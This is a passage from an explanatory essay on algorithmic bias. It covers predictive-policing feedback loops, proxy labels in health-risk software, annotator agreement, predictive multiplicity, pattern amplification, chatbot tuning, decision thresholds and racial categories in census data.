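which gives 46.4% instead of the correct 47.6%. The error grows with the difference between districts. For a pair of Oakland districts in which the busier one should get 61% of patrols, the same calculation gives about 66%. The runaway result therefore applies best to crimes that police mostly discover for themselves, such as drug possession, and much less to burglaries that victims report. This assumes that reports reflect the true crime rate and that patrols don't affect them. In a simulation of the PredPol algorithm itself, Ensign and colleagues found that it still seemed prone to runaway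 feedback with many reports in its data.

They also found that the system can correct for this by discarding a share of each district's discovered crimes equal to the share of days police spend there. Suppose police spend 90 of 100 days in A and 10 in B, and both districts have a crime rate of 10%. Police would discover about nine crimes in A and one in B. Discarding 90% of the crimes from A and 10% of those from B would leave an average of 0.9 from each, which correctly shows that the rates are equal. With this correction, the PredPol predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the right ratio. The correction depends on knowing how often police went to each district, and on officers being equally likely to notice a crime in either.

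In the urn model, patrols change the records but not the amount of crime. A prediction can also change the thing it predicts, and computer scientists call such predictions *performative*. For example, suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at an ordinary interest rate and 20% at a high rate, because the payments are harder to meet. If a bank's model predicts that 20% will default, the bank charges the high rate and 20% default. If it predicts 10%, the bank charges the ordinary rate and 10% default. The records will match whichever prediction the bank started with.

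Online pictures might have a milder effect of this kind on hiring. Guilbeault and colleagues randomly assigned 459 American adults to search Google for pictures of either occupations or unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. People who picked an image of a woman for an occupation estimated the average age in that occupation as 1.75 years lower than the unrelated-image group did, and those who picked a man estimated it as 0.64 years higher. They chose the pictures themselves, so some of the difference may reflect their existing beliefs. People in the unrelated-image group also thought the ideal age for a new recruit was lower in occupations they associated with women. If employers acted on such beliefs, the workforce could come to look more like the pictures, but the experiment measured only opinions and did not involve actual hiring.

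### Evidence that could settle whether the records match

The most direct way to check whether records match the population is to compare them with an outside count, such as the official statistics on age. For crime, surveys can provide that count, but people may conceal drug use even in a health survey, and victims can be mistaken about an offender. Some long-running studies collect young people's reports of their own offences, but we may learn little about a 40-year-old defendant in Florida from a study of teenagers in Philadelphia and one Arizona county.

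Known detection rates would also work. In the example of the two districts, dividing 200 arrests by 0.4 and 100 by 0.2 gives the true figure of 500 offenders in each. To compare the districts, an analyst needs only the ratio of the two rates. If police are twice as likely to catch an offender in the first district, and make twice as many arrests there, the districts have the same number of offenders. But detection rates are hard to find. The FBI data that Fogliato and colleagues used includes only crimes known to the police, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent crimes. The study's arrest rates are therefore probably too high as estimates for all crimes, and Fogliato and colleagues conclude that this data alone is not enough to correct a risk tool.

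A random audit doesn't require knowing the detection rate. If the offence in the two districts were tax evasion, inspectors could examine 1,000 randomly chosen residents of each. They would find about 50 evaders in each sample, give or take 14. If evasion were really twice as common in the first district, with the same total number of evaders, they would find about 67 and 33. Similarly, a police force could choose some patrols at random and estimate crime rates only from those, which would prevent the runaway effect in the urn model.

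Lenders could approve a small random sample of the applicants they would normally refuse. They would lose some money but learn how many of those applicants repay. Courts can hardly release dangerous defendants at random, so the bail researchers relied on differences between strict and lenient judges instead. They still can't use that method to learn about defendants whom even the most lenient judge would jail.

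Random selection also does not correct for what happens afterward. If officers on a random patrol search people in one district more thoroughly than in the other, they will still find more crime there.

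## Does the label measure what it is taken to measure?

Complete and correct records can still mislead people about what they mean. A hospital's accounts may list every dollar it spent on a patient without showing how ill the patient was. The best-known example of a model failing this way is software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care.

### Health costs as a measure of health need

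Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so software ranks patients. By industry estimates, such tools rate about 200 million Americans a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used tool, using data from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward anyone scoring in the top 3% for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile.

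The programme is meant for the patients who would benefit most, and health systems assume that these are the patients with the greatest health needs. The software's developers used a patient's total medical costs in the coming year as the label for need. The model predicted these costs from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and earlier costs, and did not use race.

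The algorithm predicted costs about as accurately for Black patients as for white patients. Among patients with the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5%, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. A defender could fairly say that the predictions reflected the cost data. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic referral, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, against 3.8 for white patients. Clinical measurements also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at any given score.

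The model could predict cost accurately and still misjudge health because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The difference averaged $1,801 a year for patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues write that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". For example, if each condition led to $2,000 of spending for a white patient and $1,600 for a Black patient, a correct prediction of $8,000 would mean four conditions in a white patient and five in a Black patient.

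Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the lower spending. Poorer patients may still struggle to get to a clinic or to take time away from work and children. Relations with doctors seem to matter too. Black patients trust the health system less on average, which some scholars trace to the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one might expect if treatment often came late.

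The study's most quoted figure comes from a simulation, in which removing the bias raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers swapped white patients just above the threshold for sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. The result gives an idea of how large the gap was, but no hospital could have selected patients this way in advance, because the swaps relied on the illnesses that patients turned out to have.

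A more practical experiment was to train three new models in the same way on different labels. The table describes the 3% of patients to whom each model gave the highest scores:

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
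| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Replacing total costs with chronic conditions as the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The models differed much less in overall performance, and each predicted the others' training outcomes reasonably well. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have had little warning that the choice of label affected the share of Black patients so much.

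Having doctors in the process did not help much. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, barely more than the 18.3% expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have made that share 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health with cost, keeping the same data and training process, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

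Cost is not always the wrong label. In December 2024 UCLA Health began using a model that predicts cost to choose some older patients for extra support, and planned to enrol the 250 with the highest predictions. The programme aims to reduce the use of care, and predicted cost is closer to use of care than to health need. But a patient's care can be expensive without any of the expense being avoidable. UCLA's researchers planned a randomised evaluation that could show whether enrolment makes a difference, which neither a cost label nor a health label can show.

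### Knee pain and the radiologist's grade

Two of the researchers behind the health-cost study, Obermeyer and Mullainathan, also worked on a case in which an algorithm improved on an established human measure. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from something inside it that the radiologists' standard grade misses. This grade, the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, dates from the 1950s, according to Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021). *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) points out that it was developed with a white British population.

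In a 2021 *Nature Medicine* paper, Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to judge the severity of knee osteoarthritis from X-rays. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* reports that they used 2,877 people for training and 1,295 for validation. For the label, they used patients' own answers to a questionnaire about pain during activities such as stretching the knee, instead of the obvious choice, the radiologist's grade.

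They then compared Black and white patients whose knees were rated equally severe, first by the standard grade and then by the network's score. According to slides by Obermeyer on the National Academies website, adjusting for the standard grade reduced the racial gap in pain by 9%, while adjusting for the network's score reduced it by 43%, or 4.7 times as much (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 11.8). The network's score also explained more of the pain gaps by income (2.0 times as much as the standard grade) and education (3.6 times).

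"The pain is in the knee," said Jure Leskovec, one of the researchers. The figures support only part of that, because more than half of the racial gap remained. A report cited by the UNC School of Medicine adds that psychological and social factors, such as the stress caused by racism, can contribute to pain. Grote and Keeling object that the study assumes the causes are in the knee without giving a causal explanation, and that nobody can easily tell which features of the image the network uses. It might have picked up signs of something that often accompanies pain but does not cause it. Still, differences in how people fill in questionnaires are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since an X-ray would not normally show them.

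If the researchers had trained the network on the radiologists' grades, it could have matched them perfectly and still missed whatever the radiologists missed. The result is awkward for critics who expect a model trained on data from an unequal society to reproduce its inequalities. It is also awkward for the "data reflects reality" defence, because the same X-rays can support quite different outputs depending on the label. Most people would call the better label, the patient's report of pain, the more subjective one, since a radiologist follows a fixed procedure and pain is a private experience. But the patient's report is more direct evidence of pain.

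The choice could affect treatment, because eligibility for a knee replacement depends partly on severity. According to Obermeyer's slides, replacing the radiologist's grade with the network's score would double the share of Black patients' knees that qualify among patients in severe pain. A model trained to predict pain cannot show whether the additional operations would relieve it.

### Labels that are human judgements

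Many labels record what somebody thought of a piece of text. Companies pay annotators to decide whether a comment is toxic, whether a summary is good, or which of two chatbot answers is better, and use these judgements to train and test models. There is no objective test for toxicity, so developers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign that the labels are sound.

Simple agreement can be high by chance. Suppose two annotators each mark 10% of comments as toxic at random, without reading them. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the comments. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

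κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 for these two annotators. If they had agreed on 91% of the comments, kappa would have been 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5.

A high kappa is evidence that the annotators apply some standard consistently, but it does not show which one. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a toxicity classifier that matches human labels well because both the model and the annotators treat African American dialect as toxic.

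Disagreement between annotators is also hard to interpret. An annotator may be careless or the instructions may be vague, and developers can address both problems. But a comment may also have two reasonable readings, or the annotators may have different values. *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually remove disagreement by taking a majority vote, averaging the answers or deferring to an expert, because the training method requires one correct answer for each example.

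Suppose 100 people judge a comment that mocks a minority, and 20 of them belong to that minority. If 18 of the 20 and 10 of the other 80 find it toxic, the majority label is "not toxic", by 72 votes to 28. The label accurately records what most annotators thought, but it would mislead a company that wanted to know whether the comment would drive members of the minority off its website, since 90% of the minority annotators found it toxic.

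Arzberger and colleagues asked 30 crowd workers to rate the fairness of short texts and explain which parts of their own background affected each rating. The exercise encouraged people to deliberate more slowly, admit uncertainty and imagine how others might see the text, though some of the reflection was emotionally demanding. The researchers conclude that subjectivity is part of such judgements and should not be treated as a flaw. Their study helps explain why thoughtful people disagree, but it had no outside standard for judging whether the resulting labels were better.

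Their conclusion also allows a modest kind of objectivity. "Twenty-eight of these 100 people found the comment toxic" is a true statement about the annotators, and it keeps information that the majority label discards. If a model predicts such proportions, researchers could test it by asking new people from the same groups.

Even a full record of the votes is limited by the answers people had to choose from. Arzberger and colleagues cite research finding that human preferences vary much more than language models' answers do, partly because annotators often choose between very similar answers. If both answers are long and polite, annotators can't record a preference for a short, blunt one.

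Developers also increasingly use language models as annotators. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, point out that early studies justified this by showing that the models' ratings correlated with human ones, although the human ratings may not have been valid themselves. In SummEval, a popular collection of rated summaries, people judged fluency by comparing five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5. Later studies gave language models different instructions and scales, such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and one did not define fluency. A correlation between the human and model ratings is hard to interpret when the two groups were given different instructions and scales.

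Collecting more ratings does not solve this. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) simulated a choice between several options using scores from a biased AI judge. A procedure that relied on those scores without checking any real outcomes never identified the best option.

### The reply that every label is a proxy

A defender of the original health software could reply that chronic conditions are a proxy too. A condition enters the records only when a doctor diagnoses it, and *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) notes that Black patients visit primary care doctors less often than white patients in similar health. At the hospital Obermeyer and colleagues studied, Black patients had 4.3 outpatient visits a year and white patients 4.9, although the Black patients were sicker on average.

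Even a biopsy has this problem. It may be very reliable at detecting cancer in a skin sample, but Tal points out that Black patients in the United States are typically diagnosed with skin cancer at a later stage, so their early cancers may be missing from the data. Health need is itself a proxy for who would benefit from the care programmes. Objecting to all proxies would therefore go too far, as does claiming that no data made by people is objective.

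The reply is right that using a proxy is not a fault in itself, but some proxies are better than others. Jacobs and Wallach write that construct validity is "always a matter of degree", and evidence can show which of two labels has more of it. The manufacturer's new label was still a proxy, but it hid 84% less excess illness than the old one. The likely error in diagnoses also weakens the defence, because if doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true difference in health at a given score is probably larger than the study found.

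It would be circular to favour a label because it selects more Black patients. This is a better objection, but it doesn't apply to the main evidence against the cost label, which was that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. The model trained on chronic conditions also found more illness overall, with 14.8% of all active conditions in its top group, compared with 10.5% for the cost model.

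How well anyone can check a proxy depends on why they need one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* distinguishes constructs that nobody can fully observe, such as criminal behaviour, from those that are only difficult or expensive to measure. A hospital could assess a few hundred patients in detail and compare the results with what their care cost. A court that uses arrests as a label cannot check them against actual criminal behaviour in this way, and may only be able to estimate a range of possible errors.

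### How to tell a good proxy from a bad one

One test is to compare people with the same score on an outcome the model was not trained to predict, as the health-cost study did. Standard fairness checks do not replace this test. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out that an algorithm can satisfy them and still predict the wrong quantity. The health software passed a common check because the same score meant roughly the same cost for both groups.

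Developers can also check a sample of labels against a better measurement. The sample needs to include cases that were not flagged. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), an AI model labelled job postings and was right about roughly 95% of those it flagged. Yet an estimate based on the labels was nearly 40% too low, because of errors among the postings the model had not flagged.

For example, suppose jobs with a certain feature pay $10 a day more than jobs without it. If 95 of 100 flagged jobs have the feature, but so do 35 of 100 unflagged ones, the flagged jobs pay on average $10 × (0.95 − 0.35), or $6, more. Checking only the flagged jobs would miss the 35 unflagged ones that have the feature. In the actual study, an audit of 350 postings was enough to show which kind of error was responsible.

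Another test is to check what else could explain the label. Li and colleagues examined a score meant to show whether a comment expressed gratitude. The comment's topic accounted for about 78% of the variation in the score, while its length and style accounted for only 2%. A high figure for topic is a warning sign, though some overlap is natural because grateful people tend to write "thanks". Adding the score to topic and style improved the accuracy of predicting the human labels from 0.966 to 0.983, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the score also counted a sarcastic "thank you" to an "ungrateful" person as gratitude, which suggests that it sometimes detected words of thanks rather than gratitude.

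A more direct approach is to change one thing at a time. If rewriting a comment in a different dialect raises its toxicity score while the meaning stays the same, the score is partly measuring dialect. If removing an insult leaves the score unchanged, the score fails to measure something it should. It is difficult to make sure that the rewriting changes nothing else.

Researchers seldom run the most informative of these tests. Li and colleagues reviewed 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that proposed ways of measuring social concepts in text. Eleven fully reported whether their measure was reliable, but only one fully tested whether its measure predicted an external outcome, and none fully ruled out that the measure was picking up something else, such as topic or style. The review does not report its own reliability, meaning how often a second reader would have classified the papers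 the same way.

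## Does the training add anything that is not in the data?

Even if every record is correct and every label measures what people take it to measure, the "data reflects reality" defence still depends on the premise that the learning method adds nothing. Computer scientists argued publicly about that premise in June 2020, after a program turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a sharp picture of a white man.

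### What LeCun and his critics meant

PULSE is a program that makes sharp faces from small, pixelated ones. In tweets collected by The Gradient, Yann LeCun wrote that machine learning systems "are biased when data is biased". He pointed out that PULSE relied on a network trained mainly on photographs of white people, and predicted that everyone would look African if the developers trained the same system on pictures from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's team on ethical AI, answered, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias."

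LeCun replied that he had never said data was the only cause, and he listed others, including the model's structure, the objective function and how people use the system. But he thought data had become the main one, because modern networks learn which features of a picture matter, whereas engineers used to choose these by hand. Gebru made a broader point in a talk quoted by Last Week in AI, where she said that fairness "is about society as well". For example, a balanced set of photographs would not settle whether the police should use such a program.

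Researchers could test LeCun's explanation of this error. The blurred picture has lost the detail of the original face, so PULSE searches the faces that another program, StyleGAN, can generate and returns one that matches the picture when shrunk. In The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020), the artist Mario Klingemann says that millions of faces would probably match the same pixels. He got more non-white faces out of StyleGAN by starting the search from different points, and suggested that PULSE's search caused the error.

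*PULSE* (2020) reports that the developers also tried many starting points, but this did not seem to have an effect. They concluded that StyleGAN itself generates white faces much more often than others, citing a count in which 72.6% of its faces were white and 10.1% were Black. Those figures describe the output of a trained model, not the data it was trained on. The developers acknowledge that models of this type may worsen an imbalance in their data, because they can fail to produce some kinds of picture.

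In *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024), Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues came close to running LeCun's experiment. They trained five methods twice, once on a set of photographs in which more than 80% of the faces were white and once on a racially balanced set. Each method then sharpened 1,400 blurred faces, 200 from each of seven racial categories, and a classifier checked whether the race of each result matched the original.

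| Method | Wrong race after skewed training | Wrong race after balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% |
| Pixel2Style2Pixel | 56% | 37% |
| Pixel2Style2Pixel, adjusted for fairness | 46% | 30% |
| Posterior Sampling | 33% | 31% |
| DDRM | 68% | 36% |

LeCun was right that the data matters, since every method made fewer errors after balanced training. Some of the improvement may have come from the balanced set being larger, with about 87,000 pictures compared with 20,000 in the skewed set. But error rates on the same skewed pictures ranged from 33% to 68% depending on the method, so the choice of method mattered about as much as the choice of data. PULSE, the program LeCun was discussing, improved only a little with balanced training.

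*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) uses an economic model of discrimination to argue that biased data can even lead an algorithm to favour the group that was discriminated against. Suppose a manager interviews men and women with identical CVs. Half of each group are strong candidates, who succeed in the job 80% of the time, and half are weaker ones, who succeed 40% of the time. The manager can tell them apart at interview, but hires all the men and only the strong women. A model trained on the CVs and later performance of the people hired will give men a 60% chance of success and women 80%, so it will favour women even though the two groups are equally able. If the developers had instead trained it to predict the manager's hiring decisions, it would have copied the manager's prejudice against women.

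An algorithm can disadvantage a group even when its data is correct. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) describes how school boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, so children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. The case involved no trained model, but it shows that correcting the data doesn't always remove the problem, because every name was already correct.

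### Why data alone never fixes the generalisation

During the PULSE dispute, the computer scientist Charles Isbell objected that all learning algorithms have inductive biases beyond any bias in the data. Johnson traces the reason to the philosopher David Hume, who asked what justifies expecting new cases to resemble old ones. Answering that they have done so before is circular, because it assumes that the past is a guide to the future. Johnson adds that even this assumption does little to determine what to predict, because one thing can resemble another in any number of ways.

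Suppose a court's records contain only two kinds of defendant. The young ones all had many earlier arrests and later faced new charges, while the older ones all had few arrests and faced no new charges. A rule based on age and a rule based on arrests would both match every record. But for a 50-year-old with many arrests, the age rule predicts no new charge and the arrest rule predicts one.

A learning program still gives an answer because its design favours some rules, such as simpler ones, over others. These preferences are its inductive bias. Johnson writes that "there can be no algorithm for building algorithms", meaning that no procedure could pick the right assumptions for every problem.

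LeCun said he had not been talking about inductive bias in this sense. A preference for simple rules can harm one group more than another, even though it is not a prejudice against anybody. Johnson gives the example of the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should, and many women still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving.

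Suppose the right dose is 10 mg for men and 5 mg for women, and 80% of the people in a trial are men. If a model can recommend only one dose, the dose with the smallest squared error is 9 mg. That is nearly right for men and almost double the right dose for women. The error would come from the assumption that one dose is right for everyone, even if every measurement in the trial were correct.

Johnson goes further, concluding that even an apparently neutral preference for simplicity takes on the social values of the setting where people use it. The Ambien case supports this where researchers treat men as the standard case, but it does not establish that a preference for simplicity always favours somebody.

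Some assumptions are better than others. The court could look for records of older people with many arrests, and a few dozen would probably show which rule works better. Developers can also add an assumption on purpose. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built new models for RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess inmates' risk of reoffending. They required that progress in rehabilitation never raise a person's score, even if the records showed the opposite pattern, so that scores would change in the direction prison staff expect.

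### Equally accurate models that disagree about the same person

Real records are noisier than the court's, so no rule fits them perfectly and many fit almost equally well. Suppose two models each make the wrong prediction for 10 of 100 people. If no one is in both groups of ten, the models disagree about 20 people, although both are 90% accurate. Researchers call such disagreement predictive multiplicity. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) points out that it is possible in principle whenever a model makes errors, because another model could make the same number of errors about different people.

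Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 models on medical images, such as X-rays and ultrasound scans, for the main experiments in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They trained 50 models for each combination of image type and network design. The 50 models in each group learned from the same images with the same settings, and differed only in the random numbers that set the starting weights of the last layer. For all but two of the 1,000 models, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's accuracy from that of the best in its group.

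Yet the models in a group disagreed about between 1.2% and 50% of the images, depending on the combination. For some of these patients, the diagnosis could depend on random numbers that had nothing to do with them. The count is strict, since an image is unstable if even one model out of 50 differs from the rest. Disagreement fell when accuracy rose. With breast ultrasound, a larger network raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all the models agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. But for some images, all the models agreed on a wrong answer.

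Singh and Castillo's results for prisoners are more reassuring. Using records of more than 17,500 releases, they found that models with similar accuracy agreed much more than they would in the worst case. Where the models disagree, they propose giving each inmate the lowest risk that any model assigns. This protects people from a high score that depends on an arbitrary choice of model. However, it can only increase the number of future reoffenders rated as low risk, so it makes sense only if needlessly holding someone is worse than releasing someone who reoffends.

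### When a model exaggerates a pattern

Suppose 70% of the people recorded in a job are men, and a system has to guess the sex of someone in that job from that fact alone. It will be right most often, 70% of the time, if it always answers "man". If it answered "man" for a random 70% of people and "woman" for the rest, it would be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The more accurate system therefore labels everyone in a 70% male workforce as male. This is an example of amplification, in which a model's output exaggerates a pattern in its data.

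The best-known early measurement is by Zhao and colleagues, cited in *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023). In 2017 they trained a system to identify the activity in a picture and who was doing it. Women were the cooks in 67% of the training pictures of cooking, but the system labelled 84% of the cooks in new pictures as women. Constraining its predictions to stay closer to the training proportions reduced this amplification across all activities by about 40%, with almost no loss of accuracy, so at least some of it was unnecessary for recognising pictures well.

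Laszkiewicz and colleagues ran a test closer to the example of the unknown worker. They averaged many faces and shrank the result to 16 pixels, which left almost no information about race, then had three of the methods generate 700 sharp faces each. After training on pictures that were more than 80% white, PULSE produced white faces about 97% of the time and DDRM about 94%, according to calculations from their published scores. Posterior Sampling produced about 71%. After training on the balanced set, PULSE produced no white faces, and about 63% of its output fell into a single other category. The racial mix of the training pictures could not have caused that imbalance.

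The error formula can also favour the majority. Suppose a blurred face matches 70 light-skinned faces (8 on a ten-point scale of lightness) and 30 dark-skinned ones (2). The single shade with the smallest squared error is the average, 6.2, which none of the faces has. The shade with the smallest absolute error is the median, 8, which is the majority's shade. One of LeCun's critics had predicted that using the median would produce more Black faces. In this example it gives a lighter face than the average does, though he was right that the choice of formula changes the result.

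Language models have a setting with a similar effect, called the *temperature*. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the temperature determines how strongly the program favours the most likely ones. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 70% and "she" 30%. At a temperature of 1, the program will write "he" 70% of the time. At 0.5, it will write "he" 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or 84%, of the time, and near zero practically 100%. The same trained model can therefore match a pattern or exaggerate it, depending on the temperature.

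Amplification is difficult to measure in commercial chatbots because outsiders usually cannot examine the training text. The résumés GPT-4o mini generated made women younger than men. This age gap does not match the US workforce, but nobody outside the company can check whether it matches the training text.

### What tuning adds to a chatbot

The premise that training adds nothing fits chatbots particularly badly. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text that developers have already shaped. They typically remove duplicates, spam and some offensive pages, and may give extra weight to sources they consider reliable. They then train the model further on examples of good answers that people have written or selected.

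Next, people or other models compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to build a scoring program, and adjust the chatbot to give answers that score well without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. In a standard version of this method, the ideal result is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score ÷ β)

where β controls how strongly the method discourages change. Suppose a model would give answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time. If B's score is higher by β, its weight becomes 0.30 × 2.72, or 0.82, against 0.70 for A, so the tuned model gives B 54% of the time. If the difference is 2β, it gives B 76% of the time. The answer that was less common in the training text has become the usual one because raters preferred it.

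Finally, the company running the chatbot usually adds instructions that users do not see, such as what tone to use or which subjects to avoid. Two companies can give the same model different instructions and get different answers to the same question.

Ratings and example answers are data too, so a defender could say that the chatbot still reflects its data. But these data show which answers people like or a company wants, and the defence was supposed to be about records of the world. Tuning can also make answers more accurate. For example, developers can teach the model to correct a false belief that appears on thousands of web pages. The corrected answer is then trustworthy because somebody checked it, not because it reflects the training text.

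### Which mistakes are worse

Developers also have to decide what counts as a good result. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, discuss a university that wants to predict which students will succeed. It could treat all wrong predictions as equally bad, or try above all not to miss students who need help. Fazelpour and Danks argue that people with different values will almost always want different objective functions, and so will get different models from the same records. They conclude that algorithms are not objective. This follows if "objective" means free from value judgements, but a model built to serve one purpose can still make true predictions.

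The philosopher Richard Rudner made a more general argument in 1953. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. In a passage Johnson quotes, Rudner says this depends on "how serious a mistake would be". Johnson's example is software that detects people. An accuracy of 70% might be acceptable for switching on office lights, but not for stopping a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians. Heather Douglas adds that scientists speak with authority, so they have to consider what will happen if others rely on a mistaken statement.

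The mathematics is simple for a court deciding whether to jail someone before trial. Let p be the probability that he will reoffend if released, R the harm of releasing someone who reoffends and J the harm of jailing someone who would not have. Jailing him has the lower expected harm if (1 − p)J is less than pR, which means that p must be greater than

J ÷ (J + R)

The table applies this to a man with a 60% chance of reoffending:

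| Judgement about the two mistakes | Threshold | Decision at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a reoffender is four times as bad | 20% | Jail |
| They are equally bad | 50% | Jail |
| Jailing a harmless person is four times as bad | 80% | Release |

If the court jailed 100 such men, it would detain about 40 needlessly, and if it released them, about 60 would reoffend. More data could make these numbers more precise, but it could not determine how the court should weigh 40 needless detentions against 60 crimes.

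### Whether reporting only a probability avoids the problem

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to others. On this view, a tool's developers would report 60% and the court would choose the threshold. According to Johnson, the COMPAS guide for practitioners describes a similar division, in which the score belongs to an assessment stage and interpretation and planning come later.

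Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that someone who reports a probability of 60% has accepted the hypothesis that 60% is the right figure, which could also be a mistake. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence is not the same as accepting a hypothesis. They have a point about private confidence, but a company that sells a score has to decide when it has tested the score enough. Johnson suggests that computers might come closer than scientists to the ideal reasoner this defence requires, but argues that most systems in use classify people as well as producing probabilities.

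Jeffrey's reply does apply to part of what a score-only system does. Such a system leaves the threshold to the user, and it avoids the amplification that comes from always giving the most likely answer, because "70% likely to be a man" preserves the proportion in the records. The choice of error formula can also matter less. Squared error gave an estimate of 60% for the 200 people with identical features, 120 of whom faced a new charge. Logarithmic loss, another common formula, gives the same estimate, even though it penalises confident mistakes much more heavily.

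But suppose the developers want to avoid missing reoffenders, so they count errors about the people with new charges twice. The squared-error estimate is then 240 ÷ 320, or 75%. The output still looks like a probability, but it now includes a judgement about which mistake is worse. A judge who also sets a low threshold out of caution would count the same concern twice. Users who have the records can detect the weighting by checking whether about 75% of the people with that score go on to face new charges.

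Some tools also turn a probability into a category. RisCanvi sorts inmates into low, medium and high risk, using thresholds that someone chose before the prison staff see the result. Johnson cites research that risk scores influence rulings even when the choice is formally left to a judge.

An accurate probability also depends on which people the model treats as similar. Suppose 20% of defendants over 40 face a new charge, as do 60% of defendants with many arrests. A model that uses only age will give a 50-year-old with many arrests a probability of 20%, and a model that uses only arrests will give the same person 60%. Both figures are correct for the groups they describe. The choice between them need not be a moral one, but it may change the court's decision.

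Using both facts would be better, but few people may match on both. If there are only 20 in the records and each had a 40% chance of a new charge, the recorded share could easily be anywhere from 20% to 60%. *Observational Multiplicity* (George, Needell and Ustun, 2025) studies this problem. Each label records only whether something happened, but the model has to estimate how likely it was, so the paper measures how much a person's estimate could change if the labels had turned out differently. Developers who want to follow Jeffrey's advice would need to report that uncertainty with the score, so that the court could decide whether the estimate is good enough to act on.

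## Can social categories be measured objectively?

A comparison of error rates by race or sex depends on who is counted in each group. In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica took each defendant's race from the Broward County Sheriff's Office, which classed people as Black, white, Hispanic, Asian or Native American and marked 343 cases as "Other". Benthall and Haynes point out in *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018) that the argument over the algorithm largely ignored how the office had arrived at these labels. Classifying dark-skinned Hispanic defendants differently, for example, could have changed the error rates even if every score and arrest had stayed the same.

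A clerk who writes down the wrong height has made a mistake, because the person has an actual height. It is less obvious that there is a correct answer to record for race, gender, poverty, well-being or risk.

### Why the multiracial count rose by 276%

The U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Illuminates Racial and Ethnic Composition of the Country* (2021) reports that the number of Americans of two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020, an increase of 276%. Their share of the population went from 2.9% to 10.2%, and newspapers wrote of a "multiracial boom". Over the same decade, the number of people counted as white and no other race fell by 8.6%.

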